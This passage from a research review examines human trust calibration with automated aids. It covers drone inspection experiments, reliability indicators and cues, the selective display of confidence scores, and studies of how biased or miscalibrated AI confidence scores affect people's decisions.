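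Another possibility is that people believed the indicator but expected to do badly themselves. The pictures had become dark and foggy, and people may have assumed that they would struggle with them as much as the software did. The 75% they had heard was an average, and they couldn't know that they were getting 86% right in the storm. An inspector could have understood that 50% was bad and still relied on the system because the road was hard to see. Patton's experiments give this explanation some support. People used automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves, and how demanding they felt the task to be also affected their choice.

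The last possibility is that people knew manual inspection was more accurate but didn't think it was worth the time. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint 10. They gave people 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. By these estimates, someone who chose the better method at every checkpoint, automatic for the six in good weather and manual for the 16 in the storm, would need 520 seconds, 10 more than the limit.

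In the storm, automatic inspection covered three checkpoints a minute and manual inspection 2.4, but automatic inspection gave only 1.5 correct answers a minute, compared with about 2.1 for manual. Even under time pressure, switching to manual inspection therefore made sense for people who wanted correct answers, though not for those who wanted to get through 22 checkpoints.

Okamura and Yamada doubt that speed mattered much, because people promptly did more manual inspections when given cues, even though these inspections took longer. This shows that a cue could outweigh the wish to be quick, but people without cues may still have felt that wish.

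They acknowledge that automation can have benefits besides accuracy, and propose multiplying P_man by a factor γ, which is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task by hand. With manual inspection at 86% and the software at 50%, "Auto" would be the better choice only if γ were below 0.58, which would mean a strong reluctance to inspect manually. Okamura's thesis replaces the probabilities with expected utilities, in which the value of each outcome is weighted by its probability. On that definition, an inspector who only wanted to finish on time might not be over-trusting the drone. To detect over-trust, the software would need information about what each user wanted, which button presses alone don't provide.

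### Information and advice

The verbal cue differed from the indicator in content as well as timing. The indicator showed only P_auto, so users had to recall the 75% for manual inspection, decide whether it still applied in a storm, compare the two figures and act. The verbal cue, "This choice might not be a good idea", gave them the result of that comparison as advice, which they could follow without knowing anything about the software's reliability.

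The other cues appeared under the same rule but had no words, so they offer a little evidence on whether timing alone was enough. If people needed only a well-timed interruption, all four cues should have worked about equally well. The verbal cue had the highest manual rate, though it was significantly higher only than the rates for the cartoon and no-cue groups. Okamura and Yamada think the word "choice" helped by pointing people to what they could do next. They also suspect that thunder and drone noise drowned out the tone.

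So the cue's wording probably mattered, but no group saw the same words without the cue's timing. If displaying a message on the indicator throughout the storm that most people now do better by hand had worked as well as the cue, the problem would be what the indicator showed rather than that it showed it continuously.

It is also unclear how much the people who followed the message had recalibrated their trust. They may have just done as they were told, particularly in an experiment, where a message criticising their choice strongly hints at what the researchers want. Researchers could test this by sometimes showing the message when it was wrong, such as in good weather. People who were comparing the software's ability with their own would ignore it, while those who were just obeying would switch to manual and do worse.

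In the experiment the advice was always sound, because Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather and had a good idea of how well people could see in it. In real use, the software would have to estimate P_man and P_auto, and would sometimes be wrong about which was higher. The icing experiment in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* gives reason to worry about such errors, because wrong information did the most harm when pilots received it as a command.

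### A second storm, and a drone that drifted

If the storm was too short for people to learn what the indicator meant, they should do better with more practice. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, give some evidence that they do. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight, and the weather changed between blocks. The software was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms. Some people got the verbal cue, but the groups without it are the ones that bear on the indicator:

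| Group without cues | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather first (17 people) | Good: 23% manual | Storm: 28% manual | Good: 26% manual |
| Storm first (21 people) | Storm: 46% manual | Good: 32% manual | Storm: 63% manual |

The group that started in good weather repeated the earlier result and hardly reacted to the storm. This counts against the deadline as a full explanation, because people now had 20 minutes and needed an average of about nine. (They still had a reason to hurry, since their score depended partly on how quickly they finished.)

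When the storm returned, the other group, by contrast, went from doing 32% of inspections manually to 63%, the same rate the verbal cue had produced in the first experiment. These people had only the indicator and the weather to go on. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 inspections had been enough for people to learn how the system and its surroundings worked.

But the groups also differed in other ways. According to the thesis, the people who started in good weather had read that the software's reliability was "almost perfect, close to 100%", while those who started in the storm had read only that it was accurate. The first description could easily have made people slower to doubt the software. The second group also inspected 46% of the checkpoints by hand in its first storm, before it had learned much. Starting in a storm may have kept these people from forming a habit of pressing "Auto".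 And since everyone again had the indicator, they may have learned about storms and ignored the indicator.

Another explanation Okamura and Yamada offer in this paper is that over-trust may be hard to escape. People need new evidence to change their minds, but they may have to change their behaviour first to get it. This seems to describe under-trust better, because someone who inspects every road by hand never sees how well the software is doing, while someone who keeps pressing "Auto" sees a verdict, a picture and the indicator each time.

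In a third experiment, described in Okamura's thesis, people with a similar indicator made the opposite mistake and relied too little on the automatic pilot. They could let the drone follow a marked course by itself or steer it by hand. In good weather, the automatic pilot stayed on course more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for people who did all the steering themselves. The indicator showed that the automatic pilot was highly reliable, but the 17 people without cues still steered by hand for 67% of the first stretch. In the storm, the automatic pilot stayed on course only 69% of the time, and they steered by hand for 69% of that stretch.

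Forty percent of the participants said they had taken control when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Okamura concludes that the drone's movements affected people's trust more than the indicator did, which is consistent with how drivers reacted to a swerving car. This may also explain the pothole task. Users can see at a glance that a drone is drifting, but they can't tell that a verdict about a pothole is wrong unless they check the picture. People seem to respond to what they can see the automation doing, which led them to intervene too much in the flight task and too little in the pothole task. The reliability display did little to correct this in either task.

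### What a fair comparison with the icing study would need

Okamura and Yamada say their result is inconsistent with the icing study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots with a live confidence reading had fewer stalls. But McGuirl and Sarter compared a live reading with knowledge of the aid's overall reliability, while Okamura and Yamada compared a live reading with a live reading plus a cue. Both results could be right, since a live reading may be better than an overall figure, and adding a cue may be better still.

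Testing both at once would require four groups of inspectors. Two groups would see the live indicator and two would see only the average, and one group in each pair would also get cues. The difference between the two groups without cues would correspond to the icing result.

The course would also need more checkpoints in good weather. The original had six in good weather and 16 in the storm, so the software's average reliability was 61%. Anyone who knew that figure should have inspected everything by hand, and would have been right about 85% of the time. Perfect switching would have raised this to only 87%, so a live reading could have helped very little. If three-quarters of the checkpoints were in good weather, the software would average 80%, and relying on it throughout would look better than the 75% people expect from manual inspection. Switching with the weather would get 89% of the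 checkpoints right.

The pilots also had advantages unrelated to the display. They were instructors, they flew 28 approaches, and they could feel whether a recovery was working. The inspectors were members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task and never found out whether they had been right. A fair test would give the inspectors several storms, show them the correct answers at least during practice, and pay them for accuracy instead of speed. It would also include some drops in reliability with no visible cause, so that the indicator gave them information they couldn't see for themselves.

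Finally, the groups would have to be larger than in the original experiment, where the no-cue group had 28 people. People varied so much in their use of manual inspection that a new study would need about 70 per group to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

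## Systems that show their reliability only when it should matter

People who ignore a gauge might respond to the same information if it appeared only when it could change what they do. Okamura and Yamada's drone cues appeared when someone kept choosing the worse method, but the gauge stayed on screen too. Later systems hide the reliability reading until software predicts that showing it will help. This selective display, the main alternative to continuous display, gives users less to monitor but relies on software to determine when they need the information.

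### Cues against relying too little

The first pothole experiment tested cues only in a storm, where people relied on the drone too much. In later experiments, Okamura also tested whether cues could correct too little reliance. The second pothole experiment had three blocks of alternating weather, and 32 of the 70 people got a message when they repeatedly chose automatic inspection in storms or manual inspection in good weather.

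| Starting weather | Block | Manual inspections with cues | Manual inspections without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, good | 19% | 23% |
| Good | 2, storm | 50% | 28% |
| Good | 3, good | 22% | 26% |
| Storm | 1, storm | 45% | 46% |
| Storm | 2, good | 22% | 32% |
| Storm | 3, storm | 71% | 63% |

Okamura concludes that the cues worked against both over-trust and under-trust, because people with cues changed their behaviour whenever the weather changed. But the analysis tested for changes within each group, not for differences between the groups with and without cues. In a rough comparison of the two groups using the published standard errors, only the 22-point gap in the storm after a good start stands out, at about twice its standard error. The 10-point gap in good weather, which is the evidence on under-trust, could easily be due to chance.

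Correcting under-trust could have improved the results in this task only slightly. In good weather, the software was right 88% of the time, and people who did every inspection by hand were right 83% of the time. Moving a tenth of the inspections from people to the software would therefore raise accuracy by only half a percentage point.

But the cues don't seem to have left people suspicious of the drone. When the storm ended, the people who had started in good weather relied on the software about as much as they had before it.

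### Cues for people who are steering

The third experiment used the cues in the flight task, where people could take over from the automatic pilot at any moment. The software checked every 0.12 seconds who was steering and averaged the result over the last 12 seconds. If the person had relied on the worse pilot for most of that time, a message appeared in front of the drone, warning that the choice might not be appropriate.

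| Stretch | Automatic pilot on course | People on course, steering throughout | Steering by hand, no cues | Steering by hand, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather | 93% | 79% | 67% | 51% |
| Storm | 69% | 80% | 69% | 74% |
| Good weather | 91% | 81% | 57% | 48% |

(The figures for people steering throughout come from a separate group of 20.)

The 15 people with cues adjusted to the weather, while the 17 without cues hardly did. But even those with cues steered by hand about half the time in good weather, when the automatic pilot was clearly better. Okamura suggests that reading a message while steering was too much work, and that a symbol or sound might work better.

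The averaging may also have made the cue less effective. Someone who steered by hand for 12 seconds and then let go would still count as steering too much for about six more seconds. If the message stayed up for that long, people would have seen criticism of something they had just stopped doing.

People with cues strayed an average of 2.39 metres from the centre of the course. People without cues, who had only the indicator, strayed an average of 3.51 metres, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The automatic pilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, so people with only the indicator may have done worse than if they had never touched the controls.

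### Predicting what a cue will do

Okamura's rule reacts to mistakes that a person has already made. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, try to act before the mistake. Their Predictive Reliance Calibrator decides, for each task, whether to show the AI's confidence:

1. It estimates p, the AI's chance of success on the task.
2. A model trained on records of other people working with the same AI predicts r₀, the chance that this person will hand over the task without seeing the confidence score. The model takes into account the person's earlier choices, the scores already shown and the task itself.
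3. The same model predicts r₁, the chance that the person will hand over the task after seeing the score.
4. The calibrator works out how much closer the score would bring reliance to the AI's chance of success:

   gain = |r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

5. It shows the score only if the gain is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer scores.

(The paper prints the last inequality the other way round, but its explanation and examples need this version.)

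The table applies the method to the pothole software, with invented numbers and a threshold of 10 points.

| Conditions | AI's chance of success | Predicted reliance without score | Predicted reliance with score | Gain | Score shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | 94% | 4 points | No |
| Mist | 70% | 72% | 60% | −8 points | No |
| Thick fog | 55% | 80% | 60% | 20 points | Yes |

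In clear weather, showing the score would help the operator too little to be worthwhile. In mist, it would make the operator too cautious, so the calibrator would not show it even at a threshold of zero.

The method is seriously flawed because it tries to match the rate of reliance to the AI's success rate. Someone who wants the most correct answers should always rely on whichever is more accurate, themselves or the AI. The steady operator from the earlier example is right 80% of the time in fog and should never leave a foggy picture to software that is right 55% of the time. If showing a score cut this operator's reliance from 80% to 20%, accuracy in fog would rise from 60% to 75%. But reliance would then be 35 points away from the software's success rate instead of 25, so the calibrator would keep the score hidden.

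Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores the person's ability. This flaw probably mattered less in their experiment because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%. At those extremes, matching reliance to the AI's success rate usually leads to the same decision as choosing whoever is more likely to succeed.

### Fewer scores, similar choices

The experiment used distorted images of letters and numbers, like the ones websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, people chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave the job to an AI. The AI correctly read 90% of one kind of image, 60% of another and none of the other two kinds, for an overall success rate of 50%.

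To train the model, Fukuchi and Yamada collected choices from 151 people who saw the AI's confidence on a random selection of images, from none to all of them. The model predicted about 82% of choices correctly. Another 52 people then worked with the calibrator, which used different thresholds to vary how many scores it showed.

The measure was an F-score, which is high when people give the AI most of the images it can read and few of the ones it can't. When the reliability scores to display were chosen at random, people did worse as fewer were shown. When the calibrator chose them, people did about as well with few as with many, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Timing therefore seems to matter, and showing a few well-chosen scores may provide much of the benefit of showing them constantly.

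The comparison with continuous display is less direct. Some people in the random group saw a score on every image, but the analysis fits a line through the whole group and doesn't compare those people with the ones who used the calibrator. The two groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment. The F-score measures whether people recognised what the AI could do, not how many images the team got right, so someone who correctly typed an image that the AI could also have read counted as making the wrong choice.

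People also didn't need many of the scores because they could see what kind of image they had. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 said they had used visual features such as a blue background, and only six mentioned the scores. In one successful run, the calibrator showed a score of 0.89 on the first image and no score on the next three, which were similar. It then showed low scores when unfamiliar kinds of image appeared. Leaving out scores this way wouldn't work for a fault with no visible sign, such as a dirty sensor, because the user couldn't tell that the last score no longer applied.

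A less successful run shows what can happen when scores appear too rarely. The calibrator was set to show scores on only a fifth of the images. One person gave the AI the first three images, and it failed each time without warning. The person then took over. On the fifth image, the model still predicted a 96% chance that the person would rely on the AI, and the calibrator again showed no score. The person typed the answer themselves, although the AI would have got it right.

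### A classifier that asks for help

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, sixteen engineers and scientists worked with two image classifiers, labelling 50 pictures with each. Before each decision, the screen showed "I Need Assistance" if the software predicted that it would be wrong, and "I Do Not Need Assistance" otherwise. The person had five seconds to decide whether to step in. The classifier's label and confidence appeared only afterwards.

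Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, but they estimated the reliability of each answer differently. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label, which was often high even when the label was wrong. The other used an additional network trained on examples to tell its correct labels from its incorrect ones.

In the first round, with eight people, the better self-assessment raised the team's accuracy from 90% to 95%. A classifier that is right 80% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 50 pictures. People let through an average of 4.75 of these mistakes with the worse self-assessment and 2.37 with the better one. With the better one, they also stepped in unnecessarily about four times rather than nine, and their reported trust was about 34% higher. Results were similar in a second round with eight other people, whose reported trust was about 52% higher with the better self-assessment.

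The higher trust is hard to interpret as better calibration, since the classifiers were equally accurate. People may reasonably have trusted the second one more because its requests were useful. The gains in accuracy and reliance are more convincing, though all the participants had experience with AI and worked at HRL Laboratories, as the researchers did.

This experiment tests how good a trigger is. It doesn't compare selective display with continuous display, because both classifiers flagged only some cases for help, and nobody saw a confidence score before deciding.

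The rule for asking could also make the classifier ask for less help from people who trusted it too much. In the first round, the classifier initially asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50%. That threshold dropped by five points each time a person refused and rose by five each time a person stepped in without being asked. If someone who trusted the classifier too much ignored four requests, the threshold would fall to 30%, and the classifier would no longer ask for help at 35% confidence. Under Okamura's rule, the same person would keep getting cues. The second round replaced the threshold with a network that predicted whether the person would help. This network could have the same weakness if it learned not to ask people who were unlikely to respond.

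### Comparisons with showing everything

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reported the most direct test. A robot advised people as they searched simulated buildings for gunmen and chose light or heavy armour for each search. Software estimated their trust from whether they followed the advice and their workload from how quickly they responded, then set how much of the robot's information to show. About 200 people across two studies tried these adaptive displays and fixed ones.

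Always showing the most detail led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between the most and least detailed displays on both measures. Akash and colleagues reasonably present this as a useful way to trade accuracy for speed, but the adaptive displays didn't improve decisions over always showing the most detail.

The task may have favoured full detail. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, so a building it reported as clear had a 30% chance of containing them. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen. Searching a building reported as clear therefore took an average of 9 seconds in light armour (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Someone who knew only the robot's recommendation should have worn heavy armour every time. The robot could be useful only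 if people saw the extra detail, so hiding it was bound to hurt their performance.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found more support for selective display. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with advice from a simulated AI whose confidence was always visible. After each answer, they rated their trust out of ten. Some participants got an explanation supporting the AI's advice only when their trust was below five. Others got reasons to doubt the advice only when their trust was above eight.

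When trust was low, the supporting explanations improved accuracy by 10–19% compared with giving no explanations. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt improved it by 8–20%. Always giving everyone supporting explanations brought smaller benefits and made the doctors less accurate overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly received explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

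However, their significance tests compared selective explanations with no explanations, not with explanations that were always shown. The selective explanations were also added to a confidence score that was always shown, so they support adding something to a continuous reliability display at certain moments, not removing the display.

### The case against hiding the reading

A gauge needs only an estimate of how well the software is doing, while a selective display also needs an estimate of how well the user would do and a prediction of what the user is about to choose. Okamura estimated users' performance by testing other people first, but an average can be badly wrong for an individual. For example, advice to take over in fog might suit most operators but would make an operator who struggles in fog do worse.

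Estimating what a person is thinking is even harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from earlier answers and results, and none was good at identifying moments when trust was very low or very high. The best scored about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A detector could get that score by missing half of those moments and being wrong in half of its alerts.

The absence of a score is also ambiguous. In the invented example, the calibrator showed no score at 95% reliability because the operator already trusted the software enough, and none at 70% because a score would have made the operator too cautious. An operator who took a missing score to mean that all was well would be wrong in the mist. A broken display would also show no score.

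If the software hides the reliability reading, a user can't check it before a difficult decision. This matters most when the user's plans have changed in a way the software can't detect. For example, a driver might want to check the car's reliability before starting a phone call, although nothing in their driving so far would trigger a cue.

Choosing what people see to influence what they do can also become manipulative. The calibrator at least aims to match reliance to the AI's chance of success. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes a related method that selects the explanations it predicts will bring the user's decision closest to the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion is wrong, it would select the explanations most likely to mislead the user. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling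 their trust, which would at least let them be on their guard.

A deeper problem is that if software could reliably tell whether the user or the AI would do better on each task, it could assign the tasks itself, and nobody would need a cue. Okamura leaves the choice to the user because the user is responsible for the outcome. But that responsibility gives the user a good reason to want the evidence as well as the advice.

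### Keeping the display and adding cues

These objections apply most strongly to systems that hide all reliability information until a trigger fires. They also depend on people looking at a continuous display when they need it, and the drone and driving experiments suggest that busy people often don't. Someone who glances at a gauge now and then sees a haphazard sample of readings, a little like the people who saw randomly chosen scores in Fukuchi and Yamada's experiment. A good trigger could show readings at better moments, even if it sometimes fired at the wrong ones.

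The harm done by a cue that appears at the wrong moment depends on what it shows. A well-calibrated confidence score interrupts the user but is still correct. A message that criticises the user's choice is bad advice if the software has wrongly estimated whether the user or the AI is more accurate. When the user's ability is uncertain, a cue that draws attention to the reliability reading therefore seems safer than one that recommends an action.

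A trigger can also work without estimating what the user thinks. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a robot compares what happens with what its model predicted. A large mismatch makes it reassess its chance of completing the task and report the result to its supervisor. Tests in simulation and on a real robot showed that these comparisons could detect unexpected disturbances, although the work with a human supervisor was only a demonstration. The method can't detect when a user over-trusts a robot that is behaving as predicted.

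A simple way to avoid the ambiguity of silence is to keep an unobtrusive reading in view and use cues to draw attention to it. Kunze's combination of a light strip and a vibrating seat worked much like this. Okamura's cues and Srinivasan and Thomason's explanations also supplemented a continuous reading. So the best evidence for selective cues comes from systems that kept a continuous display, and none of these experiments tested whether the cues would have worked as well without it.

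When a system combines a continuous reliability gauge with cues that appear only when needed, people who learn to expect the cues have less reason to look at the gauge. They may then miss a drop in reliability if a cue fails to appear. To test this, researchers would have to let people get used to dependable cues, then withhold one while the gauge fell.

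## Confidence scores on single recommendations, right and wrong

Many decision aids attach a confidence score to every recommendation, such as "85% sure" beside a suggested diagnosis. This way, users don't have to check a separate gauge, and the system doesn't have to pick the right moment to show a cue. Users still have to decide how much weight to give the score, which may be wrong.

### People followed the scores without doing better

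In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people each made 40 predictions about whether someone's income was high or low, with help from a model. People who saw the model's confidence score were more inclined to follow its prediction when the score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the score. On their own, people were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time.

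Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since people also struggled with the cases where the model's confidence was low. For instance, a person with a well-paid occupation but few working hours is hard to classify from those facts alone.

The two averages match those of the fog-prone operator and the pothole software. Switching gained nothing there because the software was better in both clear weather (by 15 points) and fog (by 5). If the operator had instead been right 65% of the time in both kinds of weather, the averages would have been the same, but perfect switching would have scored 80%, five points more than the software alone. The gain from switching depends on whether the person does better than the model on the cases where the model is weak.

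When there are only two possible answers, a low score is also easy to misread as a sign that the recommendation is probably wrong. The model recommends the answer with the higher estimated probability, so the score is never below 50%. If the model is well calibrated, recommendations with a score of 55% are still right more often than they are wrong.

Scores could still have helped people who followed the model too rarely. Suppose the operator in the fog example leaves 60% of all pictures to the software, and a score changes this to 80% in clear weather and 40% in fog. Accuracy rises by 3 points in clear weather and falls by 1 point in fog, an average gain of 1 point. An experiment with 72 people would almost certainly miss an effect that small, so the 2020 result is compatible with a slight benefit or none.

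Human-AI teams can do much better when people and AI find different things hard. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players, with questions written so that people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and could change its answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always picking the right AI teammate.

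The tournament shows that combining people and AI can bring large gains, but the teams got most of those gains from evidence other than the confidence scores. When teams revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35% and on the scores in 2%. Decisions based on the scores were right about half the time. In one round, an AI player answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately muted it. Different people had built the 16 AI players, and 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

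### Scores that run too high or too low

Zhang and colleagues tested how people use an informative confidence score, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a biased one in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In two online experiments with 126 people each, participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

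In the first experiment, participants saw ten practice photos but didn't learn the correct answers. Afterwards they said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI judged it correctly, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people assumed the score was accurate.

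Li and colleagues describe this as overtrust in the AI's confidence, but the participants had almost no evidence for judging that confidence. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own, which were right about 65% of the time. Even if they had seen the correct answers, ten photos would have been too few to distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80%, because chance alone moves a score out of ten by one or two.

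The bias still changed what people did over the next 30 photos. The second experiment, also in the table, gave people help in recognising the bias:

| AI's average confidence | Help in recognising the bias | Advice adopted | Rise in accuracy from first to final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
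| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in the average score, in either direction, cost people around 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that they gained with the accurate one. With the overconfident AI, the study's measure of misuse, which means following wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. With the underconfident AI, its measure of disuse, which means rejecting correct advice, rose from 73% to 83%. (These two rates must have different denominators from the adoption rate, since people could hardly adopt 57% of the advice while rejecting 73% of the correct advice. They are useful only for comparing the groups.)

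People rejected correct advice as often with the overconfident score as with the accurate one, so the extra advice they took was mostly wrong. That is why following the AI more often lowered their accuracy, even though the AI was slightly better than they were. They may have been using a cutoff, such as accepting advice scored above 65%. Raising every score by ten points would then push some doubtful advice above the cutoff, while most of the good advice was already there.

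With the accurate score, people were right about 77% of the time, assuming that their first answers were right 65% of the time. That is better than either the people or the AI did alone, unlike in Zhang's experiment. The score may not be the reason, because every participant saw one. Li and colleagues also define a well-calibrated AI by its average confidence alone. An AI that gave 70% confidence for every photo would meet that definition, but its score couldn't help anyone decide which of its answers to trust.

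### Telling people about the bias

Before the ten practice photos in the second experiment, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and had to confirm that they understood. After each photo they learned whether their answer had been right, and at the end they learned how often the AI had been right. Even so, only about three-quarters of the people with an underconfident or overconfident AI then described it correctly.

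People's accuracy hardly changed, although they now had the information to correct the scores in principle. Someone who knows that an AI reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time can subtract ten points from each score and do as well as the group with the accurate score. Those with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice than in the first experiment, but also rejected more good advice. Those with the underconfident AI, who had just read that it was better than its scores indicated, adopted only slightly more of its advice, and the difference could be due to chance.

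Their ratings of trust in the AI's predictions fell instead, from 5.2 to 4.4 with the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 with the underconfident one, although both were as accurate as before. With the accurate AI, the same feedback made no significant difference to trust. This suggests that learning of the bias lowered trust, though people in the two experiments were recruited in separate rounds.

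Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI somewhat as they would a colleague, so they see overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill. For the overconfident AI, part of the reason may simply be that the message's example exaggerated the problem. The example AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have read 80% as 60%, which is lower than their own success rate, so rejecting the advice would have been sensible. This can't explain the underconfident group, because the same mistake would have led them to accept more advice than they should.

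If designers know the size of a score's bias, it seems better to correct the score before showing it than to add a warning. If they know only that the score tends to be too high, a warning is honest, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to improve decisions.

### Labels that point the right way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In the experiment, 184 people were given 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each one, saw a simulated AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right on about 26%.

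Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it is high on a correct answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it is the other way round. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels and seven had miscalibrated ones.

| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

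The bias figures are odds ratios. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they took the advice. A value above 1 means the harmful choice was more common. Even when the AI was confidently wrong, people who had been right mostly kept their answers. The much bigger problem was that people usually ignored correct advice marked as low confidence.

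The 20-point gain is impressive, but a system that is well calibrated in the usual sense wouldn't achieve it. Such a system is still wrong on one in five of the answers it marks 80%, and those answers are miscalibrated under Fregosi's definition. For every label to be calibrated in Fregosi's sense, the AI would have to identify which of its answers were wrong, and it could then withhold them.

A rough calculation gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. It assumes that people react to each kind of label as they did here, with a similar mix of right and wrong advice. If the labels pointed the right way 80% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 16 points (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2). If they pointed the right way only half the time, they would carry no information, but accuracy would still rise by 11 points because the AI was much more accurate than the people. Good labels would therefore add about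 5 points, rather than 18.

Taken together, the labels in the experiment were close to useless. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, 8 had a label that matched whether the suggestion was right. Someone who knew this would have ignored the labels and accepted every suggestion, scoring 50%. Participants couldn't have known, because they never learned which answers were right. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves could explain some of the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated labels.

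### Why accuracy rose in one experiment and not in the other

Zhang and colleagues compared people who saw a score with people who didn't. Fregosi and colleagues showed labels to every group, and compared cases where the label was helpful with cases where it was misleading. A single experiment could produce both results if misleading labels did about as much harm as helpful ones did good.

Advice also had more room to help on Fregosi's logic puzzles than on Zhang's income predictions. Zhang's model was 10 points more accurate than the people, while Fregosi's AI was nearly twice as accurate as people had been in the pilot. A person stuck on a logic puzzle may also recognise the right answer when they see it and be able to check why it works, whereas a suggested income level gives them nothing to check. So some of the gain on the puzzles probably came from the advice itself, whatever the label.

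The quality of the score also matters. A real model's score is informative on average but often wrong about the individual case, whereas Fregosi's eight calibrated labels were right every time. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared these two kinds of signal directly in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. New participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI partner, which chose a piece and reported what it had done. The participants then said whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the AI's moves were correct.

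Some participants read a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. For others, the researchers added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. A third group saw the same expression of doubt wherever the AI estimated that its own uncertainty was high. The last column is a rough calculation from the acceptance rates.

| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right decisions overall |
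|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Doubt where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Participants clearly benefited when the AI expressed doubt only when a move was wrong. When the doubt was based on the AI's own estimate, they rejected nearly as many good moves as bad ones and did slightly worse than when the AI expressed no doubt. In this part of the data, the estimate was no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. It did somewhat better across all the recorded sessions, so it might have been of some use with easier moves. The participants were also judging recordings, so they did not face the consequences of their choices.

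In some experiments, researchers choose by hand where the system expresses doubt, or use the correct answers to assign its confidence labels. These experiments show the largest effect a confidence score could have. To predict the effect of a particular system's score, researchers need to use the score that system produces.

### Learning to correct a biased score

Fregosi's participants never found out which advice had been right, and Li's found out only during ten practice photos. With more feedback, people may be able to learn what a biased score means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, people watched moving dots for one second, saw which colour the AI picked as more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned the answer immediately. The two colours were equally common, so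 the AI's score was the only useful information.

The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores followed four different patterns. With the standard score, the best policy was to believe the AI whenever it was more than 50% confident. The best cutoff was 75% with the overconfident score and 25% with the underconfident score. The fourth score was reversed, so the AI was usually right when its confidence was low. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the cutoff people had reached by the end, calculated from the study's model of how they learned.

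| Score | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 | Best cutoff | Learned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 25% | 29% |
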